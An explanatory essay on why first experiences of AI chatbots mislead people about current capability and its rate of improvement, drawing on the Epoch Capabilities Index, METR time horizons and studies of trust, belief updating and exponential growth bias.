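# Judging how fast AI capability is changing: why first experiences mislead and how to correct for them

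## What is being judged, and how a judgement goes out of date

Many beliefs about artificial intelligence (AI) begin with a single trial. Someone asks a chatbot about a subject they know well, such as the terms of their own lease, and gets a fluent but wrong answer. They conclude that AI cannot handle that kind of question, and two years later they still think so. It was sensible to test the chatbot on a subject where they could check the answer. Their mistake was to keep relying on the result for two years while the systems changed.

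Such a trial tends to produce two beliefs, one about what AI systems can do now (a judgement of level) and one about how fast that level is changing (a judgement of pace), but it supports only the first. The misread lease is some evidence about level, at least on the day of the trial. It is no evidence about pace, which is the difference between two levels divided by the time between them and so cannot be calculated from a single observation. The chatbot could have given the same wrong answer whether the field had stood still for five years or was improving every month. People still conclude that because the chatbot got their lease wrong, the talk of rapid progress must be hype. A user who remembers the world before chatbots does have a second observation, but probably not of the same task.

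A single failure is weaker evidence than it seems, even of a system's current level of capability. Capability means what a system can do with a good set-up and a good prompt, and one user may have seen much less than that. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a case from 2025 in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to simple word problems (five of the kiwis that a boy picked were smaller than average). Every model they tested did substantially worse than on the original wording. A user who happened to use the awkward wording would have thought less of the same system. Those models are old by now, but a one-off trial can still mislead in this way.

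### What a person tries when they try "AI"

A model is the trained part of the system. In a chatbot, it is a neural network, a program loosely modelled on the brain. Its makers train it on a vast body of text to predict the next word, then train it further to hold a conversation. A version is one release of a model, and the name on the screen may not show which release it is. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, lists three releases of GPT-4o, a model from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, in May, August and November 2024.

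A model's tier is its place in its maker's range, such as a small free model or a large paid one. Anthropic has four current tiers. According to the newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the company recommends Haiku 5.5 for the simplest high-volume work, Sonnet 5.5 for well-defined everyday jobs and Opus 5.5 as the default for most tasks. Fable 5.2 is the most capable of the four, although it has the lowest version number. A frontier model is the most capable model publicly available at a given date, so a person who tried "AI" on a small free model did not try a frontier model.

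A judgement also depends on the configuration, the settings under which the model runs. These include the reasoning mode (whether the model works through a problem at length before answering), the available tools, such as web search, the wording of the prompt and the surrounding software. Software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts is called a harness. Differences in configuration can make even two expensive products hard to compare. In November 2026 OpenAI claimed that its GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that Astra ran at a setting named "xhigh" and Fable at its maximum, and that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113.

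These distinctions are easily lost when research is reported to the public. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, an audit of academic research on AI, give a hypothetical case. A clinical team tests GPT-4o mini, a small model, with no reasoning, tools or web search. The team's abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that AI fails at it. Small handicaps also compound. If nine features of a set-up each preserve 95% of the best set-up's performance, and the losses are independent, 63% of that performance remains. If each preserves 90%, 39% remains. Gringras and Salahshoor caution that real losses are not independent, because one feature can compensate for another, so these percentages are illustrations of compounding, not measurements.

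Trying "AI" once means trying one version of one tier, in one configuration, on one day, as the person with the lease did.

### Two measures of the level

Measuring how far the level has moved requires a test that stays the same. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several thousand school mathematics problems. Benchmarks become less informative over time, partly because a model may have seen the questions during training. The Yale Review recalls that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and far worse on later ones. Epoch AI also finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top and their scores no longer distinguish them.

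The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round the second problem by joining many benchmarks into a single score per model. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the current size of the index at 59 benchmarks and 264 models. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners must compare students who sat different papers. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

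1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, that is, how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three quantities together from the results, so nobody decides by hand which benchmarks are hard.

An ECI score is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 at 150. The scale is linear, so in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it. Epoch acknowledges that scores shift a little when new results come in, that a highly specialised model can score low while excelling at its speciality, and that developers can tune a model to popular benchmarks. A high score also doesn't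 guarantee that a model can do a particular job. In a test dated 17 November 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch's staff tried six models on real tasks from their own work. None of the six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch sets for employees.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, such as 50% or 80%. Researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and put the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. This means that o3 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled human around 110 minutes, though o3 itself may take more or less time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR times people on each task, runs the model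 on it around eight times, and fits a curve of the chance of success against the logarithm of the task's length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The figure's main limitation is the set of tasks it is based on. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws on over a hundred tasks, all in software. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and a horizon of about two minutes for making real coffee. The error bars have extended to about a factor of two in each direction, and further for recent models. Estimates of the horizon's doubling time range from about four months to about seven. The ECI is more convenient for judging the age of an impression, because it has moved in a nearly straight line.

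### How fast the level has moved

Two errors of judgement matter when a level is changing. Anchoring means staying too close to an initial value or impression when later evidence should move the estimate. A user who decided in 2024 that chatbots cannot read contracts is anchored if they attribute several good readings since then to luck. The recency effect means giving the latest observation too much weight relative to the whole series. A user who has followed AI for years makes this error if they decide after one disappointing release that progress is over.

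Since September 2024 the top score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI gets this figure by fitting a straight line to the scores of 13 models, each the highest scorer at its release, using data from 1 September 2026. The line starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Models without reasoning had gained only 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speed-up to April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before it and about 15 after, so the estimate of the recent pace doesn't depend much on where the series is split.

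Newer figures may point to a faster pace. Epoch's line, extended to mid-November 2026, reaches 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174. Globaïa, which redraws Epoch's data as charts for the public, shows Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 that month, at the top of the range. But Epoch changed the statistical model behind the index on 4 November, and the same chart has GPT-4 at 122, compared with 126 in the September data, so part of the jump may come from the change of scale. According to a METR assessment relayed by Globaïa, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year since, on Anthropic's own version of the index. That is a speed-up of 1.9 times, which falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Concluding from one November record that the pace has changed would be another case of the recency effect. Fourteen points a year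 is the best-supported figure for the past two years, though it may well be too low for the last twelve months.

The top-ranked model changes much more often than the level of capability would suggest. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted little more than three months by Epoch AI's count. From February 2024 to June 2026 the top model changed 17 times, with a median lead of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Some of these changes reflect tiny differences in score. GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 with 150.29 points to 150.00, a gap well within the margin of error. A claim to have tried "the best model" might therefore be out of date after seven weeks, even though the impression that model gave is not.

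### The arithmetic of a stale impression

If the level rises at a steady pace, the error in an old impression is simple to work out:

error in points = age in years × points gained per year

At 14 points a year, someone who still judges AI by a trial from 18 months ago underestimates it by 21 points (22.5 at 15 points a year). That is about the difference between GPT-4o, at 128.8, and GPT-5, at 150.0.

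We can check the formula against scores in Epoch's September data, using pairs of models that each led the index or came within about a point of the lead when released.

| Older and newer model | Months apart | Formula, at 14 a year | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Claude Fable 5 | 6 | 7 | 7.4 |
| o3, GPT-5.5 Pro | 12 | 14 | 14.7 |
| o1, Claude Fable 5 | 18 | 21 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 15 | 17 | 21.2 |
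| GPT-4, Claude Fable 5 | 39 | 45 | 36.3 |

The close agreement in the top three rows is expected because Epoch fitted its line to those models. The formula is less accurate for impressions from before September 2024. Its estimate is too low for GPT-4o because the first reasoning models raised the top score from 130.0 to 136.6 in one step, and too high for GPT-4 because progress was slow for the first year and a half after that model. The formula is therefore best kept for people who remember only the date. Those who can name the model they used should instead look up two scores in the same edition of the index and subtract.

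It also assumes that they tried a frontier model, and many will not have. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, in March 2026. It scored 146.3, when GPT-5.4 Pro already scored 158.6. Anyone who took Nano for the state of the art on the day it came out underestimated the frontier by about 12 points, which is more than ten months of progress at 14 points a year. This error is added to the one that grows as the judgement ages.

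A harder problem is that the index is an average, and progress is uneven across tasks. In Epoch's formula, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Between a model at 129 and one at 150, the 21-point gap from before, the expected score rises from about 21% to 59% on WeirdML and from about 3% to 72% on ARC-AGI. On a much easier or much harder benchmark, the same gap might make almost no difference, because both models would score near 100% or near zero. Rankings also differ by task. When Fable 5.2 came out, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that it beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a coding benchmark but trailed it on one for business workflows.

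Nobody has estimated a difficulty or a slope for reading one particular lease. A user whose chatbot misread their lease eighteen months ago can infer from the 21 points that the old result is now weak evidence about current models. To find out whether a current model reads the lease correctly, they have to give it the lease.

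## Why a first encounter with an AI system sticks

Someone who has decided that chatbots cannot read leases has little reason to try a newer one, even though the test would take only a few minutes, so the old impression can last for years. Researchers have studied how a few early answers, or a description read beforehand, affect what people later believe about a system and whether they keep using it. Most of these experiments fit into a single session, and most of the systems in them stay equally capable throughout. The results are therefore useful evidence about how people judge a system's current capability, but it is less clear whether they apply to how people judge the pace of change.

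### Errors that come early

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether people's trust in a system depends on when they see its mistakes. They showed 111 people the same 40 photographs of insects and related animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an image classifier, a program that identifies what is in a picture. An entomologist on the team had actually written the labels, 19 right and 21 wrong. About half the participants saw all the right labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first. About half of each group had at least a year of university coursework in entomology, while the rest, mostly computing students, knew little or nothing about insects. After every five pictures, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

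The order of the labels did not significantly affect the novices' trust. They trusted the classifier either way and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they could not tell wrong labels from right ones. Experts who saw the errors first reported much lower trust on average than experts who saw them last. The published test statistics imply that the interaction between expertise and order explains about 20% of the variation in average trust left after accounting for their separate effects.

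The study's design partly guarantees the difference in that average between the groups. After 20 pictures, one group of experts had seen 19 right labels and the other had seen none, so even perfect judges would have disagreed for much of the session. The change in trust is better evidence. The running share of right labels fell from 100% to 47.5% in the first group and rose almost as much, from 0% to 47.5%, in the second. Trust fell clearly in the first group but rose only slightly in the second. After everyone had seen all 40 labels, the experts who had started with the errors also gave a lower estimate of the system's accuracy than those who had finished with them.

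The experts' written comments fit this pattern. Of the 28 who started with correct labels, 21 wrote that their trust had fallen. Of the 27 who started with wrong ones, only 8 wrote that it had risen. Another 11 wrote that they did not trust the system at all, and 5 wrote that their trust had fallen, although the last 19 labels were all correct. One expert noticed that the system got much better towards the end, but by then considered its earlier mistakes "too scandalous".

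Low trust was reasonable here, since the system got more than half the labels wrong. On a longer trust questionnaire at the end, the effect of order fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if order had no effect, and 0.05 is the usual cut-off). The evidence that a bad start affected the experts is therefore stronger for their estimates of accuracy than for their final trust.

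The person with the lease resembles these experts. People who test a chatbot on a subject they know well can see its mistakes, but an early mistake also affects their later beliefs more. Nourani and colleagues suspect that novices would react the same way if they could recognise the errors.

People may also stop using the system. In an experiment cited by Nourani and colleagues, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it and favour humans instead, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Other work in the same review suggests that people forgive a human who has broken their trust more readily than a machine, and that lost trust in a machine is hard to win back. The insect experts had to look at all 40 pictures, but a user at home can give up after the fifth bad answer and never see the nineteen good ones.

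### How far new evidence moves a belief

Even people who keep watching an AI system tend to adjust their expectations too little. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 American adults work with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten rounds each. The assistant was scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on planning a day trip and 90% on questions about photographs. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. Either way, they then saw the assistant's answer and the correct one, and estimated the chance that its next answer would be right.

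The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical account of how far evidence should move a belief. For a run of right and wrong answers the rule comes down to

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n₀ is how firmly the person held the belief at the start, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier answers. Take a participant who starts at 30% with a firmness of 10. A right first answer should raise the belief by 0.7/11, or 6.4 points. Real participants moved on average 52% as far as the rule prescribes, which in this example would be 3.3 points.

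The benchmark was not especially demanding, because Biswas and colleagues calculated n₀ for each person from that person's own prediction of what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer. Participants therefore moved only about half as far as their own predictions implied. The 52% comes from the 3,430 changes of belief that passed the strictest quality checks on those predictions. Looser checks, which admitted up to 6,560 changes, gave 47% to 49%.

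This under-reaction applies to both successes and failures, so it tends to preserve whatever belief came first. It cannot by itself explain why the insect experts lost trust so much faster than they gained it.

Believing the assistant was more accurate also led participants to let it answer more often. Among those who thought it equally accurate, participants who were more confident in their own ability used it less. If this holds outside the laboratory, people who are good at a task may be the slowest to try a newer system on it, even though they are best placed to notice an improvement.

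### From one task to all of them

When an AI system misreads a lease, that is no direct evidence about how well it handles translation or spreadsheets, but people often generalize to such tasks anyway. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues, 2026) notes, in its review of earlier work, a tendency to decide that a language model simply can or cannot do something.

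In the experiment with the scripted assistant, participants who ended one task ten points more optimistic started the next three to four points more optimistic. At that rate, someone who left a task believing the assistant was right 30% of the time would begin the next one 18 to 24 points lower than someone who left at 90%. Part of this gap could reflect lasting differences between optimists and pessimists. But experience itself also carried over. The researchers randomised the order of the tasks, and the assistant's real accuracy on the previous task predicted the next starting belief when they left participants' stated beliefs out of the calculation.

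Biswas and colleagues treat it as irrational to let an AI system's performance on one task affect expectations about an unrelated task. That standard seems too strict for real systems, where the danger is in inferring too much. Someone who knows nothing about how an assistant plans trips may reasonably take its handling of grammar as weak evidence, and an index such as the ECI would mean little if a model's results on different benchmarks were unrelated.

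Some evidence suggests that people do this more with AI than with other people. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The researchers chose AI systems that scored roughly as well as the human partners on each topic. Two thirds of the participants saw the real scores after each estimate.

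The analysis applied item response theory, the kind of statistical model behind the ECI, to participants' estimates as well as to actual scores. Participants expected an AI partner's abilities on the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a human partner's, although the real correlations were similar. For example, after the first round, participants with weaker AI partners lowered their estimates on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where they had already been underestimating the AI.

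Participants did recognize some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. A statistical model with four separate abilities fitted their estimates better than a model with one. But even in the last round, their estimates for the separate topics were still too close to the AI's overall average. The study covers one kind of task and dates from January 2023, so its participants had far less experience with chatbots than most people have now.

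Some errors may encourage this kind of generalisation more than others. A bookkeeper who cannot add two numbers will probably not manage a tax return, but an AI system can fail at a task people find easy and still succeed at one they find hard. Raux and Dreyfuss (2025) found that people rate a system's accuracy lower after an error on an easy task than after an error on a hard one. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* and test whether such errors also make people less likely to use a system.

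In the experiment, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from very simple to fairly complex. Depending on the group, the tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random draw set the price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. This gave participants a reason to bid what using the tool was worth to them.

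Several of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Seeing more errors did lower the bids, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But participants bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.16). The prediction that this gap would widen with several errors also failed.

Another prediction was that errors on easy diagrams would do at least as much harm as two additional errors on hard ones, within a margin of five cents. This held when three errors on easy diagrams were compared with five on hard ones, but narrowly failed when one was compared with three. Even the successful result is weak evidence that difficulty matters, because two extra errors cost only two or three cents. That is less than the margin, so the prediction could hold even if difficulty made no difference.

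There is still some evidence that errors on easy tasks are especially damaging. They had a slightly worse effect than errors on hard tasks on participants' general expectations of AI (p = 0.036). Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, five errors on easy diagrams also lowered bids more than five on hard ones. The researchers had not predicted this second result, so another study needs to confirm it. For now, there is better evidence that use depends on how many errors a person sees than on how easy the failed tasks were.

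Even the number of errors had less effect than it should have. Suppose a participant took the tool's record at face value and expected to write a workable prompt 60% of the time. A turn would then be worth 27 cents after one error, 21 after three and 15 after five. Actual bids also started at 27 cents but fell only half as far. The 60% is a guess chosen to match the first bid, so the calculation is rough, but it agrees with the under-reaction to the scripted assistant.

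### What people expect before they start

People can form an impression of an AI system before it gives its first answer. In the experiment with the scripted assistant, participants' starting estimates of accuracy were about 8 points higher for each extra point of general trust in automation, measured on a five-point scale. What people hear about a particular model may have a similar effect.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 people one of six AI systems to use, three GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic. Participants first read a page introducing the model by name, with its release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a stronger model than the one they would use (GPT-5 instead of GPT-3.5, for example), and the rest read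 about a weaker one. Everyone then used their assigned model to recreate a picture, write to an employer about a sales job, and invent funny phrases to fit strings of letters.

Before the tasks, participants in the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and those in the undersold group at 4.79. The gap, about two thirds of a standard deviation, is fairly large for a study of this kind. After the tasks, the oversold group had revised its opinion down and the undersold group up, but according to Morabito and colleagues the gap did not close completely.

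The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work, which depended on the model people actually used. It did affect how they worked, most clearly on the phrases. Participants whose model was oversold sent more and shorter messages, often just asking for another attempt, and submitted phrases closer to the model's wording. Those whose model was undersold built more on what it gave them.

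Whether the model had met participants' expectations and how capable they felt when working with it predicted how their opinion of it changed, but how well they had done did not. This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge AI from personal experience, because two people can produce equally good work with the same model and come away with different opinions of it.

The study has two weaknesses that matter for the claim about persistence. First, its written procedure places the first opinion survey before the page that described the model. If that order is right, the description cannot have caused the initial gap. Random assignment alone would rarely produce so large a gap, so the written procedure may be wrong. Second, the main text reports no significance test for the gap that remained after use.

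The two groups also used different mixes of models. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so two thirds of the oversold participants had a bottom-tier model and two thirds of the undersold had a top-tier one. Their opinions must therefore have changed partly in response to real quality, although the researchers adjusted for this in one of their analyses. The people with the higher opinion had, on average, the weaker model, which makes any remaining gap more striking.

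If the result holds up, the person whose chatbot misread the lease will expect little from the next one. A correct reading should improve their opinion, as good results did for the undersold group, but perhaps by less than is warranted.

### When the first encounter goes well

The same habits lead people to overestimate AI when the early evidence is good, or when they cannot tell that it is bad. Someone who moves from the photograph questions, where the scripted assistant was right 90% of the time, to the grammar task, where it was right 30% of the time, trusts it too much on the second task. The novices in the insect study overestimated a classifier that was wrong more often than right. A tenant who does not know what a break clause is could be equally impressed by a fluent misreading of one.

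Many people also start with a high estimate of AI ability. Trivia players who never saw any real scores expected, on average, that an AI partner would beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and a human partner by 0.8. Feedback corrected most of this within the first four to six sets, and estimates moved slowly after that. After all 16 sets, participants still rated the stronger AI partners about 0.6 questions above human partners who were about equally good.

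A good first impression seems to wear off faster than a bad one if the user can recognise mistakes. The insect experts who started with correct labels lowered their trust when the errors arrived. Kelly and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people with a good first impression of a system later predicted its performance more accurately than people with a bad one, perhaps because people who like a system keep paying attention to it.

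Many users do not check, however. Seymour and colleagues watched 20 students use Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. Most took the mere presence of citations as a sign that an answer was sound. One student asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and was reassured by a link to a health service website. The student did not discover what the page was about until the interviewer asked. It offered training in talking to people in distress, under a name that happened to include the word "thyme". The student still thought the answer was probably right because it sounded logical. Users remember an encounter like this as a success unless someone asks them what the cited page is about.

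### From a lasting impression to a misjudged pace

Participants in these experiments were asked how accurate a system was, how much they trusted it or what they would pay to use it, but not how fast it was improving. People who hold on to an old view of a system's ability do not necessarily underestimate how fast it is improving.

Suppose AI capability rises 7 points every six months, the ECI's rate of 14 a year, and a user starts with a correct belief about it. Every six months they try a current model and close a third of the gap between their belief and what it can do. After two years they are about 11 points behind. The lag then levels off at 14 points, because each half-year adds 7 points and each trial removes 7. From then on the user's belief is a year out of date, but it rises as fast as the technology, so they judge the pace correctly. A user who never tries another model is 28 points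 behind after two years, and the error keeps growing.

The closing of a third is an invented figure, and real learning is less regular. But the example separates two problems that are easy to confuse. Slow learning delays a person's view of the level, and distorts their view of the pace mainly in the early period, while the lag is still growing. Giving up leaves them with no view of the pace at all, only a single old observation. Algorithm aversion may therefore do more harm to judgements of pace than under-reaction does. (People can also misread the pace from perfectly good observations, for instance by underestimating compound growth, but that is a separate error.)

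The insect study comes closest, of the experiments described here, to testing a system that improves. For the experts who saw the errors first, accuracy jumped from zero to 100% partway through, but most of them did not report any growth in trust. However, the session had only one abrupt jump and lasted about 20 minutes, and nobody had told them to expect a change. A new AI model usually comes with a new name and a lot of publicity. The experiment with misleading descriptions suggests that such signals can shift expectations, so users might revise their views more readily after a release than the entomologists did. They might also revise them too far if the publicity overstates what the model can do.

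A direct test would have to run for weeks or months. Participants would use a system that improved between sessions, each time estimating its current accuracy and forecasting its accuracy at the next session. A second group would start later. If the early starters gave lower estimates than the newcomers but forecast the coming improvement equally well, their first encounter would have distorted only their judgement of how accurate the system was at the time. If they also forecast too little improvement, it would have distorted their judgement of how fast the system was improving as well.

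The interviews with Copilot users are limited evidence of what people assume when nobody runs such a test. Many of the 20 students believed that asking the same question later would bring the same answer, as long as the web sources had not changed. Anyone who assumes this overlooks the possibility that the model itself will change, and has no reason to repeat a failed trial. The sample is tiny and comes from a single university, so we cannot infer from it how common the belief is. But the students also often blamed their own prompts when Copilot failed to find what they wanted, and a user who thinks a better prompt would have worked has a reason to try again.

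## Why people misread the pace of change

People who try a current model every few months can still misjudge the pace of change, even though two observations are enough to calculate it and they soon have five or six. They may misremember earlier trials, give one trial too much weight, or keep using tasks that do not show improvement. They may also go wrong when they extend the pace into the future, because people are poor at continuing a series that grows by a percentage.

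### Growth that compounds

A country has 974 cases of an infectious disease, and the number grows by 26% a day. Without using a calculator, how many cases would you guess it will have in 30 days?

The answer is about one million. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked students at Swiss universities this question in March 2020, when COVID-19 had closed the country's schools and most of its shops. The median answer was 15,000, and 90% of the students answered too low. If cases had risen by the first day's increase of 253 every day for thirty days, the total would have been about 8,600, so the typical student allowed for very little compounding. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate a quantity that grows by a constant percentage.

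The best-known experiment on the bias is by Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975). In one version, participants saw a pollution index rise over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and predicted its value five years later. Continuing the same growth gives about 22,000, but 90% of participants answered less than half of that. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) reports that seeing more of the series does not improve predictions. It also reports that such answers fit a simple model in which people apply a constant growth factor, but typically one that reflects less than a fifth of the true exponent. The index multiplied by about 2.7 each year. With a fifth of that exponent, it would multiply by only about 1.2 each year and rise from 148 to about 400 in five years.

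Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and warns against citing it uncritically. The Swiss students made the same error on a different task, so the case for the bias no longer depends on that study. The bias also appears in personal finance. Suppose someone repays a $1,000 purchase in twelve monthly payments of $100. The annual interest rate is about 35%, not the 20% that the extra $200 suggests, because the borrower owes less each month. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that households more prone to such errors borrow more and save less.

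People can also misjudge growth they have already lived through. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to estimate the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and so underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The study didn't test judgments of AI, but someone looking back over several years of AI with only a vague memory of the early systems could make the same mistake by remembering them as better than they were.

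Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. Many of the Swiss students expected other people to underestimate the growth but underestimated it themselves. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) found that participants strongly overestimated their own accuracy.

Changing the question works better. When Schonger and Sele described the same growth as a doubling every three days, the median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000. When they asked how long the country would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which was correct. Lammers and colleagues had some participants estimate cases over 15 days in steps of one doubling time, which raised their final estimates by 173%. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) reports that falling series are also easier to continue than rising ones.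 That might be a reason to describe AI progress by how fast errors shrink, though the experiment did not test this.

How much of this applies to AI depends on the measure. The ECI has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year, so a straight line predicts it well, but time horizons grow by a constant percentage. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months, which is within the range of published estimates, and someone sees it go from one hour to two. If they extend a straight line from those two correct observations, they will expect six hours two years later, when continued doubling would give 32.

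### Expecting a trend to fade

In other experiments, people underestimate even trends that do not compound. Forecasters who continue a series by eye tend to predict values that are too low when the series is rising and too high when it is falling, a habit known as trend damping. The traditional explanation is that they anchor on the last value.

Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested that explanation online. Participants played an adviser to a company, looked at its last 50 sales figures on a graph and marked where they expected the next eight. Some curves were speeding up and others were levelling off, with a range in between. Participants predicted too much change on shallow curves and on those that were levelling off fast enough. If they had simply adjusted too little, they would have predicted too little change on every curve.

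The mix of curves in a session affected participants' forecasts, so they may have been drifting towards the average of the other curves. But damping also appeared in a further experiment in which each person saw only one series. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people expect things to grow at a rate they have learned from everyday life, and pull their forecasts of unusual trends towards it. On this account, someone whose sense of normal technical progress comes from cars and washing machines will expect AI progress to slow down before looking at any data about it.

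Expecting growth to slow is often sensible. Populations, tumours and the use of new technologies usually grow quickly at first, then slow as they run out of room or resources. In forecasting competitions that used 1,001 real series, and later another 3,003, assuming that the current trend would weaken made longer-range statistical forecasts more accurate. Gardner (2015) treats this assumption, called damping, as an important part of conservative forecasting, and argues for choosing the amount by a more objective method than personal judgement.

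So a person who expects AI progress to slow is not necessarily biased, because they are applying a rule that works on average across thousands of series. But AI progress has not been a typical series for the past few years. The ECI's pace more than doubled with the first reasoning models, so anyone who damped the trend in the summer of 2024 moved their forecast in the wrong direction. One speed-up does not make damping a bad rule for the next five years, but it shows that the rule can be badly wrong when a new method arrives.

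### The first result and the latest

Someone who has tried five models in two years also has to combine five results into one opinion, and the order of the results can affect it. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, describe a belief as a number S between 0 and 1. In a simple form of their model, a piece of evidence of strength s changes it as follows:

favourable evidence: S rises by s × (1 − S)

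unfavourable evidence: S falls by s × S

A bad experience therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one, and a good experience raises a weak belief more than a strong one. For example, a user's belief might start at 0.5, followed by one good experience and one bad one, each of strength 0.4. If the good one comes first, the belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42. If the bad one comes first, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. The two experiences are the same in both cases, but the later one determines whether the user ends up doubtful or impressed.

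Hogarth and Einhorn expect this recency effect when people revise their opinion after each item. When people give a single judgement at the end of a short series of simple items, their model predicts that the first item dominates, because people anchor on it and only adjust for the rest. If the items are complicated, people go back to revising after each one, which again favours the latest. In a long series, people respond less to new evidence and the early items regain their influence, which may partly explain why the entomologists never forgave the classifier's early mistakes.

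People who follow AI news and reassess the field with every release may therefore overrate the latest one. Someone who has tried a chatbot a few times, and forms a view only when a colleague asks whether AI is getting better, is more likely to rely on the first trial. These predictions come from a general model of belief, which Hogarth and Einhorn did not test on judgements of AI.

### Why steady improvement can feel like none

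Even a user with a perfect memory and no bias can misread the pace if they notice only whether a system is worth using. For example, suppose a programmer uses a coding agent, a model in a harness that lets it write, run and correct programs largely on its own. The agent must get 50 steps right to complete a job that takes the programmer an hour by hand, and each new generation makes half as many errors per step. The programmer spends 15 minutes checking the result and, if it is wrong, another 90 repairing it.

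| Errors per step | Chance that the whole job is right | Average time with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 104 minutes |
| 4% | 13% | 93 minutes |
| 2% | 36% | 72 minutes |
| 1% | 61% | 51 minutes |
| 0.5% | 78% | 35 minutes |
| 0.25% | 88% | 26 minutes |

The first three generations are all slower than doing the job by hand. A programmer who tries each of them sees three failures and may conclude that nothing is changing. The fourth saves nine minutes and the fifth saves 25, so the same programmer now reports a breakthrough, although the error rate has been halving all along. These figures only illustrate the threshold effect, because real agents catch some of their own mistakes and errors are not independent.

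Further improvement eventually becomes invisible again. Suppose a benchmark is as sharply graded as ARC-AGI but much easier, with a difficulty of 110. Under the formula behind the ECI, a model at 129 should get about one question in 55 wrong, and a model at 150 about one in 4,400. Someone who asks five questions of this difficulty a week would see an error about every eleven weeks with the older model and almost never with the newer one. They could use both for a month and notice no difference, despite the year and a half of progress between them. This is the ceiling effect, and it is worse for users who cannot spot the few errors that remain.
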